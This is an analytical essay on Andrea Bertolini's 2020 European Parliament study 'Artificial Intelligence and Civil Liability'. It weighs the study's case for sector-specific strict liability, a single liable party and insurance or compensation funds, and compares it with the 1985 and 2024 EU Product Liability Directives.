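# Andrea Bertolini's 2020 European Parliament study "Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability"

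## What the study is and why it rejects a single rule for all AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* is a 132-page study of civil liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, in cases where artificial intelligence causes the harm. Andrea Bertolini, then an assistant professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, wrote it at the request of the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs and finished it in July 2020. Its opinions are his and not necessarily Parliament's.

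Bertolini argues that the EU should write separate liability rules for each kind of AI application, and that each set of rules should name one party from whom the victim can claim. He thinks naming one party only works with separate rules, because the right party to sue over a drone differs from the right party to sue over a hospital's diagnostic software.

### The debate before July 2020

Parliament had started the discussion itself, three years earlier.

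- **February 2017.** Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It proposed liability without fault for those who control and benefit from robots, backed by compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also floated a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which drew an open letter of protest.
- **November 2019.** A panel that the European Commission had appointed, the New Technologies Formation of its expert group on liability (the Expert Group), published its report. It found that national laws gave victims basic protection, but that some features of the new technologies could make claims hard to win.
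- **February 2020.** The Commission published a White Paper on AI. A companion report on safety and liability warned that national reforms could fragment the EU market.
- **April 2020.** The Legal Affairs Committee publicly discussed a draft report that proposed a single EU regulation on liability for AI systems.

Bertolini did not review the committee's draft article by article because it could still change, but he devotes much of the study to arguing against the kind of law it proposed.

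Bertolini's position is older than any of these documents, and he traces it to his 2013 article "Robots as Products", which argued for looking at particular robotic applications instead of robots in general. He also draws on the 2014 guidelines of RoboLaw, a European research project he worked on, for criteria to decide which technologies deserve a lawmaker's attention. The criteria are how new a technology is, how much impact it is expected to have and how widely it is expected to spread.

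### One accident, several kinds of claim

Suppose a partly automated car hits a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The kind of liability she relies on determines what she has to prove.

Fault-based liability is the general rule in every EU member state. Under this rule, a pedestrian hit by a car must show that she suffered harm, that a particular person acted carelessly or intentionally, and that this conduct caused the harm. If the driver was looking at a phone, she can realistically prove this. If the car was steering itself, she may have to argue that the driver should not have switched on the automation or should have taken back control sooner, and it may be that nobody was careless.

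Contractual liability requires a legal relationship that existed before the accident. A passenger who had booked the ride through a mobility company has one, and she can argue that the company owed her a safe journey and failed to provide it. Lawyers usually regard this as the easier claim for a victim, but it is not open to the pedestrian, who has no contract with anyone involved.

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault. If the law makes the car's owner strictly liable, the owner can be liable even after behaving carefully, but the pedestrian must still prove her injury and its link to the car. The owner may still have some defences. Strict liability with no defences, or almost none, is called absolute liability. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive (the 1985 Directive) makes manufacturers strictly liable, but only if the victim can prove that the product was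 defective.

The party that compensates an injured pedestrian may not be the one that caused the crash. Recourse is that party's right to recover the money from others who contributed to the harm. For example, a car's owner might compensate the pedestrian, then seek the money from the manufacturer whose sensor failed.

Bertolini uses this crossing as an example and counts six possible defendants: the owner, the driver, the manufacturer, the internet provider, the operator of the "smart road" and the mobility company. Suing only one risks picking the wrong one, and suing all six may cost more than the claim is worth.

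### What counts as AI

A legislator who wants one liability rule for AI must first define AI. Bertolini argues in the study's opening chapter that no existing definition is usable in law.

Bertolini begins with five reference works in five languages. He reads them all as describing machines with human-like intelligence, which misses most of the field, since most researchers build tools for a set task and many of those tools resemble no human faculty. Researchers' own definitions are little better. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", so the same program can count as intelligent for one goal or setting and not for another. In the standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig collect eight definitions and prefer the "rational agent", a system that acts to achieve the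 best expected outcome.

Bertolini then asks what would happen if a statute adopted that last definition. It would cover chess programs, which nobody needs protection from, but not a system that chose its actions badly, which is more likely to hurt someone. The chess example is fair, but the other is weaker because a competent drafter would refer to what a system is designed to do, and the law would then still cover one that performs badly.

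The study compares fourteen definitions of AI from governments and international bodies against seven criteria, including whether AI is a science or a system, whether it includes hardware and whether human intelligence is the benchmark. The definitions differ widely. Spain's strategy described AI as a branch of science and engineering, while Finland's described it as devices and software that learn and make decisions almost as people do. A Singaporean document on financial services grouped AI with data analytics and covered any technology that assists or replaces human decision-making. A bank's scoring spreadsheet would arguably fit the Singaporean definition but not the Finnish one.

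What people call AI also changes over time. Bertolini quotes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Spam filters and translation software, for example, use machine learning, but people stopped thinking of them as AI once they became ordinary.

This alone is not enough to support the study's conclusion. Statutes use broad terms, and courts manage to apply them. The 1985 Directive applies to "products", which include both electricity and pharmaceuticals, and the EU has since defined AI systems in its AI Act of 2024, so a definition is possible. The better argument is that even a well-drafted definition would group together technologies that raise different liability questions. A smart toothbrush and a diagnostic system may both learn from data, but that shared feature doesn't determine how bad an accident could be, who could have prevented it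 or who could have insured against it. The same algorithm can also raise quite different problems depending on its use. Facial recognition is fairly harmless when it unlocks a phone but not when it is used for mass surveillance.

### Why existing law keeps accidents apart

European legal systems already have different liability rules for medical malpractice, road accidents, dangerous activities, nuclear plants and harm done by children. Bertolini sees no reason to merge the rules for two of these fields just because both start using AI. He explains the purpose of keeping them separate more fully in a second study for the same committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025, "the 2025 study"). Liability rules influence whether and how people carry out an activity, and lawmakers want different things from surgeons, drivers and financial intermediaries. A single rule for AI would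 override lawmakers' choices in one field after another as the technology spread.

The word "operator" illustrates the problem with a single rule. Most drones have an operator, and Bertolini thinks it sensible to hold that person liable. A privately owned driverless car typically has none. In a hospital, the word might describe the doctor using the system, whom he would rather shield from lawsuits. One statute covering all three would either hold the wrong person liable in some cases or use a term so loose that victims would again have to guess whom to sue.

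One objection is that victims of AI face some of the same obstacles in every sector, because the systems are opaque and complex and many firms have a hand in them. The Expert Group built its case on those shared features. Bertolini also relies on them when he argues for strict liability, so he cannot consistently hold that AI applications have nothing important in common. But the disagreement is narrower than the study's tone suggests. He acknowledges that he and the supporters of a general law agree that liability should fall on the party best placed to identify, control and manage a risk, which is the core of what he calls the risk-management approach. He denies that one statute can say who that party is for every application, and the drone, the car and the hospital are good evidence for that claim.

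The study presents this as a rejection of "technology neutrality", a phrase with several meanings in EU law. It can mean that a rule sets a result and lets firms choose the technique, that the law treats the same conduct alike online and offline, or that regulators do not favour one technology over a rival. Bertolini objects only to neutrality as a drafting method, the hope that general enough wording will cover future technologies. His counterexample is the 1985 Directive, which formally covers nearly every product but which claimants have used mainly in a few fields. In the 2025 study he adds that the Directive still needed reform when the technology changed, despite its neutral wording.

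### Separate rules, made at EU level

Bertolini instead proposes separate liability rules for different classes of AI applications. The legislator would first identify a class whose members share technical traits and raise similar legal and social concerns. It would then examine how European and national law already treats that class and what incentives the law creates. It would write a new rule only if it found a real failure in existing law. Self-learning toothbrushes, for example, would very likely not need one. Drones and driverless cars both move through public space with some autonomy, but they form two classes because they differ in technology, in the accidents they cause and in the businesses around them.

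Bertolini wants the EU to write these rules, preferably as regulations, which apply directly in every member state, rather than directives, which each state turns into its own law. He wants this because liability affects how products are designed. By 2020, Germany and the United Kingdom had both legislated on automated driving, but they assigned responsibility differently. German law held drivers liable for failing to supervise the car and resume control when needed. British law required owners to install safety-critical updates and limited the insurer's liability if they didn't. A manufacturer selling in both countries would face two sets of legal pressures on the design of one vehicle. If more countries passed their own laws, firms would have to satisfy each of them, and victims' protection would depend on where the accident happened. National systems would also be hard to undo once in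 place.

This is more a forecast than a finding, because the study shows that the two laws differ, but not that any manufacturer changed a car or stayed out of a market as a result. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the Commission shared the worry.

Bertolini also argues that narrow rules would intrude less on national law than a general AI liability law. Under the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality, the EU should act only where states cannot do the job well enough themselves, and no more than necessary. A general law would fit poorly with both principles. As AI entered medicine, for instance, the law would bring malpractice cases under European rules without anyone having decided that it should. Narrow rules would leave national law unchanged outside the areas they cover. However, they would create a different kind of fragmentation. A company selling one system into ten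 sectors could face ten liability regimes, even if each was uniform across the EU.

### Gaps, delay and general-purpose systems

The drawbacks of regulating AI by sector have grown since 2020. The study put general AI decades away and said in a footnote that language systems used for chatbots posed no significant risk when used as intended. It assumed that AI tools would have well-defined functions in given settings. By 2026, the same language model may draft a contract, write software and comment on a medical scan. A rule for diagnostic systems would cover the model when a hospital deploys it for diagnosis, but might not when a patient describes her symptoms to it at home. Sector rules also take time to write, and people can be hurt in sectors that don't have them yet.

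In September 2024, Parliament's own research service drew the opposite conclusion from Bertolini's and recommended a broader scope for a proposed AI Liability Directive, as Agence Europe reported in *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. According to Bertolini, the service even suggested a directly applicable regulation on liability for software.

Bertolini partly addresses the problem of gaps. In 2020 he proposed keeping a reformed 1985 Directive as a general rule for whatever the special rules did not cover. National fault and contract law would still be available, so no victim would be left without any law to rely on. He also suggested a dedicated agency or group of experts to watch for technologies that needed prompt action. But he considers the unreformed directive a poor route to compensation, and national law costly and uncertain for victims of complex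 technology. People not covered by the special rules would depend on a reform he regards as insufficient for AI.

The 2025 study addresses newer systems more directly, though briefly. It cites large language models as a further reason against a single rule, since the term "AI" now covers systems ranging from these models to industrial robots. It predicts that lawmakers will eventually stop regulating AI as such and go back to regulating medicine, capital markets and road traffic, with AI in mind. This approach works reasonably well for a general-purpose model in professional use, because liability would follow the activity. It works less well for the patient at home, who is not taking part in any regulated activity. It also fits poorly with the original definition of a class, which required shared technical traits as well as shared concerns, because a general-purpose model is the same technology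 in every use.

Bertolini concedes that many separate laws may take more time and money than one, but argues that narrower subjects make for shorter and better-focused debates. A general law may not pass quickly either. The Commission proposed the cross-sector AI Liability Directive in September 2022, and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records its formal withdrawal in October 2025. That one failure does not prove that a dozen sector laws would have fared better, and Bertolini seems to have adjusted his position. His 2025 study still praises class-by-class rules for their precision, but its main recommendation is a single strict-liability regime for high-risk AI systems in all sectors.

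## Why the study finds the Product Liability Directive inadequate

Bertolini would keep the 1985 Directive only as a fallback, and he raises five objections to the text as it stood in 2020. These objections reflect a concern about the cost of suing, which better drafting would only partly address.

### How a claim works

A victim who sues under the 1985 Directive must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the producer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it and when it went into circulation. Lawyers distinguish manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design is unsafe. Inadequate warnings also count as a defect.

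The injured person can sue the manufacturer, the maker of a faulty component, a company that put its brand on the product or the firm that imported it into the EU. If she cannot identify the producer, she can sue the supplier, unless it names the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time. She has three years to sue, and her right expires ten years after the product went into circulation.

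The producer can then avoid liability by showing, for example, that the defect probably arose after the product left its control, or that mandatory rules made the defect unavoidable. It can also use the development risk defence, which applies if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

The European Commission's *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018), its five-yearly report on the directive, describes a claim by a rider who was thrown off when the front brakes of a two-year-old motorbike seized without warning. He won without having to identify the exact fault, because expert evidence pointed to a defect in the brakes and other bikes of the same type did not have the problem.

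### The five objections

The study's first objection is that the 1985 Directive may not cover some software. The Directive covers movable goods, and its drafters had tangible, mass-produced ones in mind. Software inside a car is part of the car, but a program that someone downloads or uses over the cloud might count as a service, which the Directive does not cover. Bertolini accepts that a mobility company and a carmaker may need different rules, but he sees no similar reason to treat software differently from other products.

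Bertolini also objects to the definition of a defect. To decide what safety people can reasonably expect, a court may have to ask whether the producer should have foreseen a particular misuse. He argues that this brings fault back into a system meant to work without it, a point scholars have long debated. A similar problem arises when a court asks whether a safer design would have been worth the money, which is close to asking whether the producer was careless. *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, by Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues, compares thirteen European legal systems on whether courts look only at safety or also weigh a product's risks against its benefits.

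This matters most for design defects, which are likely to be common in AI. The motorcyclist could compare his brakes with those of other bikes, but if every car of a model runs the same faulty software, there may be no sound car for comparison. The victim may not even know whether a sensor failed or the network connection dropped, and the connection could be another company's responsibility.

Bertolini considers the development risk defence especially damaging because it excuses producers that kept up with the state of the art, which makes liability depend on care. Member states may remove the defence, and five have done so: Finland and Luxembourg for all products, Hungary for medicines, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products derived from the human body. However, the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) found only marginally more claims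 per person in these states than elsewhere. The comparison is rough, since three of the five removed the defence only for certain products, but it suggests that the defence has mattered less in practice than Bertolini implies. It could matter more for systems that learn after they are sold.

Bertolini and the Commission agree that causation is the hardest thing for a victim to prove. Suppose a self-driving car hands control back to its driver when a sensor fails, and then crashes. Even if the victim proves that the sensor failed, the producer can answer that the car had no defect, because it was designed to switch off the automation when a sensor fails, and that the driver caused the crash by reacting badly. In a 2017 vaccine case, the EU's Court of Justice made proof somewhat easier by allowing national courts to infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence,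 even when the science is inconclusive. But this depends on each country's rules of evidence.

Finally, the directive limits which losses can be compensated. It covers property damage only above €500 and only if the property was mainly for private use. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, and it is unclear whether it covers lost data. Excluding the product is reasonable when a hairdryer catches fire and burns its owner, because the hairdryer is a small part of her loss, but it is less reasonable for a car, whose value can be a large part of the loss.

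Bertolini gives the example of a faulty sensor that makes an autonomous car run into the car ahead. He gives no figures, but suppose repairs cost €400 for the other car and €1,200 for the autonomous one. The producer would owe nothing under the directive, because the €400 is below the threshold and the €1,200 is damage to the defective product itself, which the directive doesn't cover.

Bertolini accepts that insurance might still pay both owners, but points out that the producer would then not bear the cost of its own defect and could gain an advantage over a competitor that had spent more on safety. He also expects such cases to become common. Ordinary fault rules usually apply when a human driver dents a bumper, but the same dent becomes a question of product liability when software is driving. A law meant for occasional serious accidents then has to cover everyday ones.

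### What the 2018 evaluation can show

Bertolini had to explain why the Commission had recently reached a more favourable view. He quotes its evaluation, which covered 2000 to 2016, as finding the directive "fit for purpose" and "future-proof". However, the first phrase reports the position of businesses at a 2017 conference, and the second comes from a summary of stakeholders' views in the consultation. The Commission itself concluded that the directive had broadly met its objectives and "continues to be an adequate tool", but that concepts such as product, defect and damage needed clarifying. It had too little evidence to draw a firm conclusion about new technologies. Its evaluation was therefore more cautious than Bertolini's quotations suggest.

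Bertolini challenges two kinds of evidence behind that conclusion. One is the support of stakeholders, who were mostly businesses. Researchers interviewed 457 firms by phone, while the public consultation drew replies from 48 consumers. Most consumer associations thought the directive protected producers better than consumers. The Commission itself warned that the responses were not statistically representative.

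Bertolini also points to the small number of lawsuits. The researchers found 798 claims in 28 countries over 17 years, fewer than two per country per year. The European Commission suggested that safety rules and other remedies had reduced the need to sue, and that producers preferred to settle. Bertolini replies that few claims do not mean few injuries, because victims may have been discouraged from suing.

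The count cannot settle this disagreement. It leaves out confidential settlements and, for France, all first-instance decisions. Victims won about 60% of the cases, but that figure excludes people who never sued, and those with weak evidence were probably the least likely to sue.

Bertolini also cites the study that the Commission ordered for its evaluation, which found that in around 20% of cases, claimants relied on the directive but courts awarded compensation on another legal basis. Of these cases, 68% were decided under contract law and 21% under general tort law, which covers harm outside contracts. He takes this as a sign that the directive gives victims too little protection. But a court might also choose contract law because it offers an easier route to the same result. The breakdown covers only 14 countries and does not count victims who ignored the directive from the start. The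 Commission's evaluation repeats the 68% without making clear that it applies to only a fifth of the cases, which makes contract law look far more dominant than it was.

The breakdown by product type is also hard to interpret. Of the 547 cases the researchers could classify, 21% involved raw materials, 16% pharmaceuticals, 15% vehicles and 12% machinery. Bertolini infers that people use the directive mainly when the claimant is a business or when a lot of money or someone's health is at stake. This is plausible, but the table does not show who sued, how much they claimed or how many accidents each type of product caused. Vehicles, which are complex consumer products, appear almost as often as pharmaceuticals.

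The researchers found only one case about new digital technology. A Bulgarian claimant wanted about €800 for files lost from an external hard disk, but could not prove that the files had been on the disk before it failed, or what losing them had cost. One case is weak evidence, but it fits Bertolini's prediction that claims like this fail for lack of proof.

### Why easier proof would not be enough

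The Expert Group accepted much of this criticism and proposed to help victims mainly by changing the rules of evidence. If a victim had shown that a technology caused her harm, but proving a defect was disproportionately difficult or expensive, the producer would have to prove that there was none. The group also wanted devices to record what they do where appropriate and proportionate, which it called "logging by design". If the records were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume what she needed them to prove unless the defendant showed otherwise.

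Bertolini objects that the first proposal helps only after the victim has proved causation, which is the hardest part. The Expert Group left the burden of proving causation with the victim and listed factors that might justify lightening it, such as the likelihood that the technology had contributed to the harm. It offered the list as guidance for national law, so outcomes could still differ between countries.

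Bertolini answers the logging proposal with the example of a robotic hand. An amputee drives a car using a prosthesis that turns nerve signals into movements and keeps a log. He crashes, perhaps because the hand misread a signal and moved when he did not intend it to. The manufacturer hands over the complete log, so the presumption in his favour never applies. He has to find the relevant signals in a huge log and show that the hand misread one of them. He must then show that the accident would not have happened otherwise, and that the misreading came from a defect that was already there when surgeons fitted the hand. Even if he manages all this, the manufacturer's engineers can still offer another interpretation, and they know the device much better than his expert does.

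A victim with a serious injury might find a lawyer and an expert willing to take the case, but for a dented car, the analysis would cost more than the repair. I think this argument about cost is the strongest part of Bertolini's case, because it does not depend on the incomplete litigation data. It is also why he prefers to change what the victim has to prove, instead of making the same things easier to prove.

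### What the 2024 Directive changes

The European Parliament and Council have since replaced the 1985 text with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (the 2024 Directive), which answers some of the objections much better than others.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive largely settles whether software is a product. It covers software whether it is installed on a device or runs in the cloud, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software.

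A defect still depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect, so Bertolini's complaint about fault remains. But courts must now consider a product's ability to learn after its release. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The recitals also provide that a product can be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection, even though internet access is not part of the product.

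The 2024 Directive goes further than the Expert Group did in easing the victim's burden of proof. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the producer refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes them, and the producer can try to rebut the presumption.

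The driver with the robotic hand would be better off under these rules. The court could order the manufacturer to present its data in an understandable form, if the effort was proportionate. The driver would not have to prove every step, but he would probably still need an expert to show that a defect was likely, and the manufacturer could still use its better knowledge to rebut the claim. Courts will have to decide what "excessively difficult" means, and Bertolini criticised the Expert Group for similarly vague wording.

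The development risk defence, which Bertolini wanted to correct, remains and is the part of the law that has changed least. It now covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, for instance through updates, so a company cannot rely only on what was known on the day of sale. Countries that had already removed the defence may keep their rules. Others may remove it only for specific types of product, and only if this is proportionate and in the public interest.

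The new rules on damage are more generous. They remove the €500 threshold, as *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes, and the option for countries to cap a producer's total liability. They also cover property used both privately and for work. The table applies the old and new rules to the car accident and to two of Bertolini's other examples, a failed hard drive and a smart sensor that leaves the air conditioning on while a family is on holiday.

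| Loss | 1985 Directive | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| €400 of damage to the other car | Not covered | Covered, unless the car is used only for work |
| €1,200 of damage to the car with the faulty sensor | Not covered | Not covered if the carmaker installed the sensor |
| Private files lost from the hard drive | Uncertain | Covered, unless the owner can restore them for free |
| High electricity bill from the air conditioning | Not covered | Not covered |

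The producer therefore owes €400 of the €1,600 loss from the car accident, instead of nothing. If the owner had bought the sensor separately and fitted it herself, the car would count as other property, and she could claim the remaining €1,200 from the sensor's maker. Otherwise she has to rely on her insurance or her rights against the seller.

Few people would go to court over €400, even if the claim were easier to prove. Consumer groups may be able to help, because the 2024 Directive allows representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many people. If the same sensor fails in thousands of cars, a joint claim could be worth bringing. Joint claims would help much less when each accident has a different cause.

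In his 2025 study, Bertolini judges the new directive insufficient for AI. The legislators defend it on the grounds that it gives victims the same protection whatever the technology and gives businesses legal certainty. A defender could add that it was never meant to cover every accident. Victims can still use contract law, fault-based claims and national strict-liability rules for operators, and a producer that had to pay without proof of a defect would also be paying for other people's mistakes. This defence is reasonable for a law about producers, but it does not help a victim who cannot tell whether the producer, the driver or someone else was responsible.

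### When the new rules apply

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left out products released that day, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December". The 1985 Directive still applies to older products. Since claims under it expire ten years after a product goes into circulation, victims could use it until December 2036.

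Member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that about a third had published draft bills, and Faegre Drinker (2026) found that many were making no progress and that national differences were already appearing.

Delays matter because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim may not get the new presumptions until its parliament acts. A regulation, which Bertolini preferred, would have applied in every member state on the same day.

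## How the study chooses one liable party and gets the victim paid

Even with easier rules of evidence, a victim still has to work out whom to sue. Bertolini proposes that the legislator name one liable party in advance for each class of application. Under this "one-stop-shop" approach, as he calls it, the victim claims the whole compensation from that party, which then settles with anyone else who contributed to the harm.

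### Choosing who pays

Once the legislator has picked a class of applications, the main test of the existing law is whether injured people actually get paid and whether those who benefit from the technology bear the cost of its accidents. Other factors are whether the users are professionals, how large the market is and whether insurers are likely to offer cover.

If existing law fails this test, the study would have the legislator make the party best placed to identify, control and manage the risk strictly or even absolutely liable. Managing a risk mostly means spreading its cost over many people through insurance or prices. Bertolini thinks a victim deserves at least partial compensation unless she alone caused her injury. He would prefer to spread even the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

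The rule is meant for alternative causation, where several parties may have caused the harm and nobody can show which one did. *AI & Civil Liability*, a later chapter from Bertolini's research centre, predicts that automation will make this more common. When two ordinary cars collide, one of the drivers is usually responsible, but many more parties could be responsible when a car is automated.

According to the Expert Group, most national laws hold all the possible culprits jointly liable in such cases, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Under the minority view, nobody is liable because the evidence against each one is insufficient. The majority rule makes the problem less severe in much of Europe than Bertolini's account suggests. But joint liability doesn't make a lawsuit cheap, and the victim still has to identify the possible culprits.

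### What one accident costs

The pedestrian on the zebra crossing, with her six possible defendants, might have lost €6,000 and have a one-in-three chance of suing the right party. She might also have to spend €5,000 that she can't recover even if she wins. These figures are illustrative, as Bertolini gives none. On average she would get back €2,000, so the claim is not worth bringing. With the same odds and costs, it would be worth bringing only if her loss exceeded €15,000. She could sue all six, but if that added more than €1,000 to her costs, she would lose money even if she were certain to win.

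Now suppose the law makes the producer liable. She shows that the car hit her and what her injuries cost, and the producer pays her €6,000. If the producer has 100,000 cars on the road and 50 such accidents happen each year, it pays €300,000 a year, or €3 per car. It can add either this amount or the premium for insurance against it to the price of the car, so the people who benefit from the automation share the cost. The real figure would be higher, since claims cost money to handle and some accidents do far more than €6,000 of damage.

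The producer may not be at fault. If a faulty signal from the smart road caused the crash, the producer can use its right of recourse against the road's operator. It then has to prove what went wrong, as the pedestrian would have had to. But it has engineers and access to the car's data, and it sees all 50 accidents. It can also agree with its suppliers in advance on how to split such costs and stay out of court.

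Recourse works less well when the liable party is small. A private drone owner who pays a victim and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer faces much the same problems of proof as the victim did. Bertolini concedes this when discussing drones, warning that the weaknesses of the 1985 Directive could limit recourse.

His model is the Consumer Sales and Guarantees Directive, the EU law on faulty goods in force when he wrote. A consumer whose new washing machine doesn't work can go straight to the shop for a repair or replacement, and in some cases for a refund or a lower price. The shop usually has no control over the machine's quality, but it is easy to find and can claim against the manufacturer afterwards. Bertolini thinks this protection also encourages people to buy, but offers no data.

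The comparison with shops shows that EU law already holds a party liable because it is easy to claim against, even if it was not at fault. The comparison is less useful as a guide to cost, because a shop has a contract with the customer and rarely owes more than the price of the machine, whereas a car producer could owe the cost of lifelong care to someone with whom it has no contract.

Bertolini also warns against defining the liable party so loosely that the definition covers several firms, because each would have to insure against the same accident. Six insurers would each charge less than the full €3, since someone else might have to pay. But six policies have six sets of overheads, and insurers tend to charge more when they can't tell what they are covering.

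### Insurance, funds and caps

Bertolini supports compulsory insurance as a way to make sure that the liable party can pay, but only where insurers have enough data to estimate the risk. For a new technology, they may not know how often accidents will happen or what kinds to expect, and a small market, such as the one for robotic prostheses, may never produce enough data. If the law still requires insurance, a firm that can't find affordable cover can't sell its product.

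In such cases, Bertolini suggests considering a compensation fund that pays victims automatically. Producers, service providers or users could finance it through a special fee, or the state could pay. The fund's fee-setters have no better data than an insurer, but a fund can raise its fees after a year of high claims, and a public fund can draw on taxes. The drawback is that a flat fee charges careful and careless producers the same amount.

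A cap limits how much the liable party must pay, which makes a large risk easier to insure. International conventions already cap liability for nuclear accidents and for damage that aircraft cause on the ground. Bertolini accepts caps in principle, particularly alongside strict liability, but wants a separate cap for each class of application, proportionate to the harm that class can do. A cap that suits a small recreational drone could compensate someone hit by a car for only a fraction of her loss. He also thinks that very low caps could be unconstitutional where fundamental rights are at stake. Caps conflict with his goal of full compensation, because the victim bears any loss above the cap unless a fund or her own insurance covers it.

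### A machine as the defendant

Sometimes so many firms contribute to a service that none is an obvious choice to hold liable. For these cases, Bertolini leaves open the option of using a version of the "electronic person" that Parliament suggested in 2017.

Bertolini argues that a machine cannot deserve rights or bear blame. Machines are products, and some human has always designed, used or modified them. Punishing one would be pointless, since it doesn't fear the penalty, and destroying it would only hurt its owner. He adds that if anyone ever built a machine that freely chose its own ends, the law should ban it.

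Bertolini has in mind something like a company. Suppose a data supplier, a software developer and a financial firm jointly offer automated investment advice. The law could treat the system as a legal entity with its own assets, insurance and entry in a public register. A client who lost money through an error would sue that entity, and the three firms would bear the cost according to their shares in it. The register would also show who profits from the system. Bertolini considers this useful for high-frequency trading, where programs that all sell at once can deepen a market fall. He doesn't think the idea suits driverless cars.

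The Expert Group saw no need for electronic persons, because people and companies can already bear the liability. It also feared that an electronic person's limited assets would cap liability, and that victims would pursue the firms behind it. Bertolini replies that people can abuse any legal form, and that courts already look behind a company when its owners use it to commit fraud. The law could also require an electronic person to carry insurance or post a bond large enough to cover likely claims.

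This answers the worry about unpaid victims, but not the objection that an electronic person is unnecessary. The three firms could set up an ordinary company today, with the same register entry and insurance. An electronic person would add something mainly if the law required the firms to create one. Bertolini himself says other legal tools are preferable for most, if not all, existing applications.

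### Does liability make anyone more careful?

The scheme assumes that safety regulation, competition and the fear of a bad reputation will make producers careful, so liability rules can focus on getting victims paid. Bertolini calls the deterrent effect of liability "highly questionable", and *AI & Civil Liability* says liability rules have "little or no effectiveness" in changing behaviour before harm occurs. If that assessment is wrong, a system that ignores fault could make products less safe.

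Bertolini's empirical evidence comes from small aircraft in the United States. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied a 1994 law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Aircraft of the same model have the same safety features, and the manufacturer can do little about a plane it sold 18 years ago. So if accidents change when a plane passes that age, the likely reason is that its owner and pilot are behaving differently. The 2008 working paper of the same title used a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the results to match the whole fleet.

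Accidents became less likely once owners could no longer sue. Tabarrok put the fall at about 13.6% in his Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Much of the fall came from people flying somewhat less and avoiding riskier flights, such as those at night. They also filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will bear the loss.

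This is poor support for Bertolini's premise. The study holds the manufacturers' behaviour constant, so it can't show whether liability makes them build safer aircraft. In Helland and Tabarrok's working paper, the model predicts that manufacturers invest less in safety when they are liable for less. And the pilots clearly did respond to a change in who would pay, so the study is better read as a warning about guaranteed compensation. The owner of an automated car might put off a software update if she knew the producer would pay for any crash. The warning hardly applies to the pedestrian, who can do little about how the car behaves.

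Liability can also affect safety through prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that the liability costs of American small-aircraft makers rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new planes by 90%. People kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. If automated cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, liability costs high enough to slow their sales could lead to more deaths. A cost of €3 per car would not slow sales, but the aviation case shows that liability costs can grow much larger when manufacturers remain liable for decades.

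Bertolini also cites Polinsky and Shavell (2010), who argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that liability adds little to the safety of widely sold products, because customers avoid products with a reputation for hurting people and regulators set minimum standards. Researchers had examined only a few such products and had found no measurable improvement in safety from liability for any of them. Polinsky and Shavell weigh this uncertain benefit against legal expenses of more than a dollar for every dollar that reached a victim.

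But Polinsky and Shavell are nearly as sceptical about compensation, which Bertolini wants liability to provide. They point out that many victims already have insurance, and conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost. They also consider the case for liability stronger when a firm injures strangers, who can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. The pedestrian is a stranger to the carmaker, so their argument gives the least support to dropping deterrence in the example Bertolini relies on.

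Bertolini answers the objection about cost well. The American figure comes from a system in which the parties dispute defects and causes, and his one-stop-shop is meant to avoid most of those disputes. Even if legal expenses matched the compensation, the illustrative €3 would become €6.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that Polinsky and Shavell had surprisingly little evidence, only anecdotes about falling sales and a brief review of inconclusive studies. They doubted that any body of law could survive if it had to prove its benefits in this way. They also objected that Polinsky and Shavell's article left out the basic principle that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable.

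That principle is awkward for Bertolini too. Under his scheme the victim gets paid, but perhaps by a party that did nothing wrong, and the party responsible may only face a claim from another company. Many victims would probably accept this if the alternative were no payment, but someone whose child died because a firm ignored a known fault might not.

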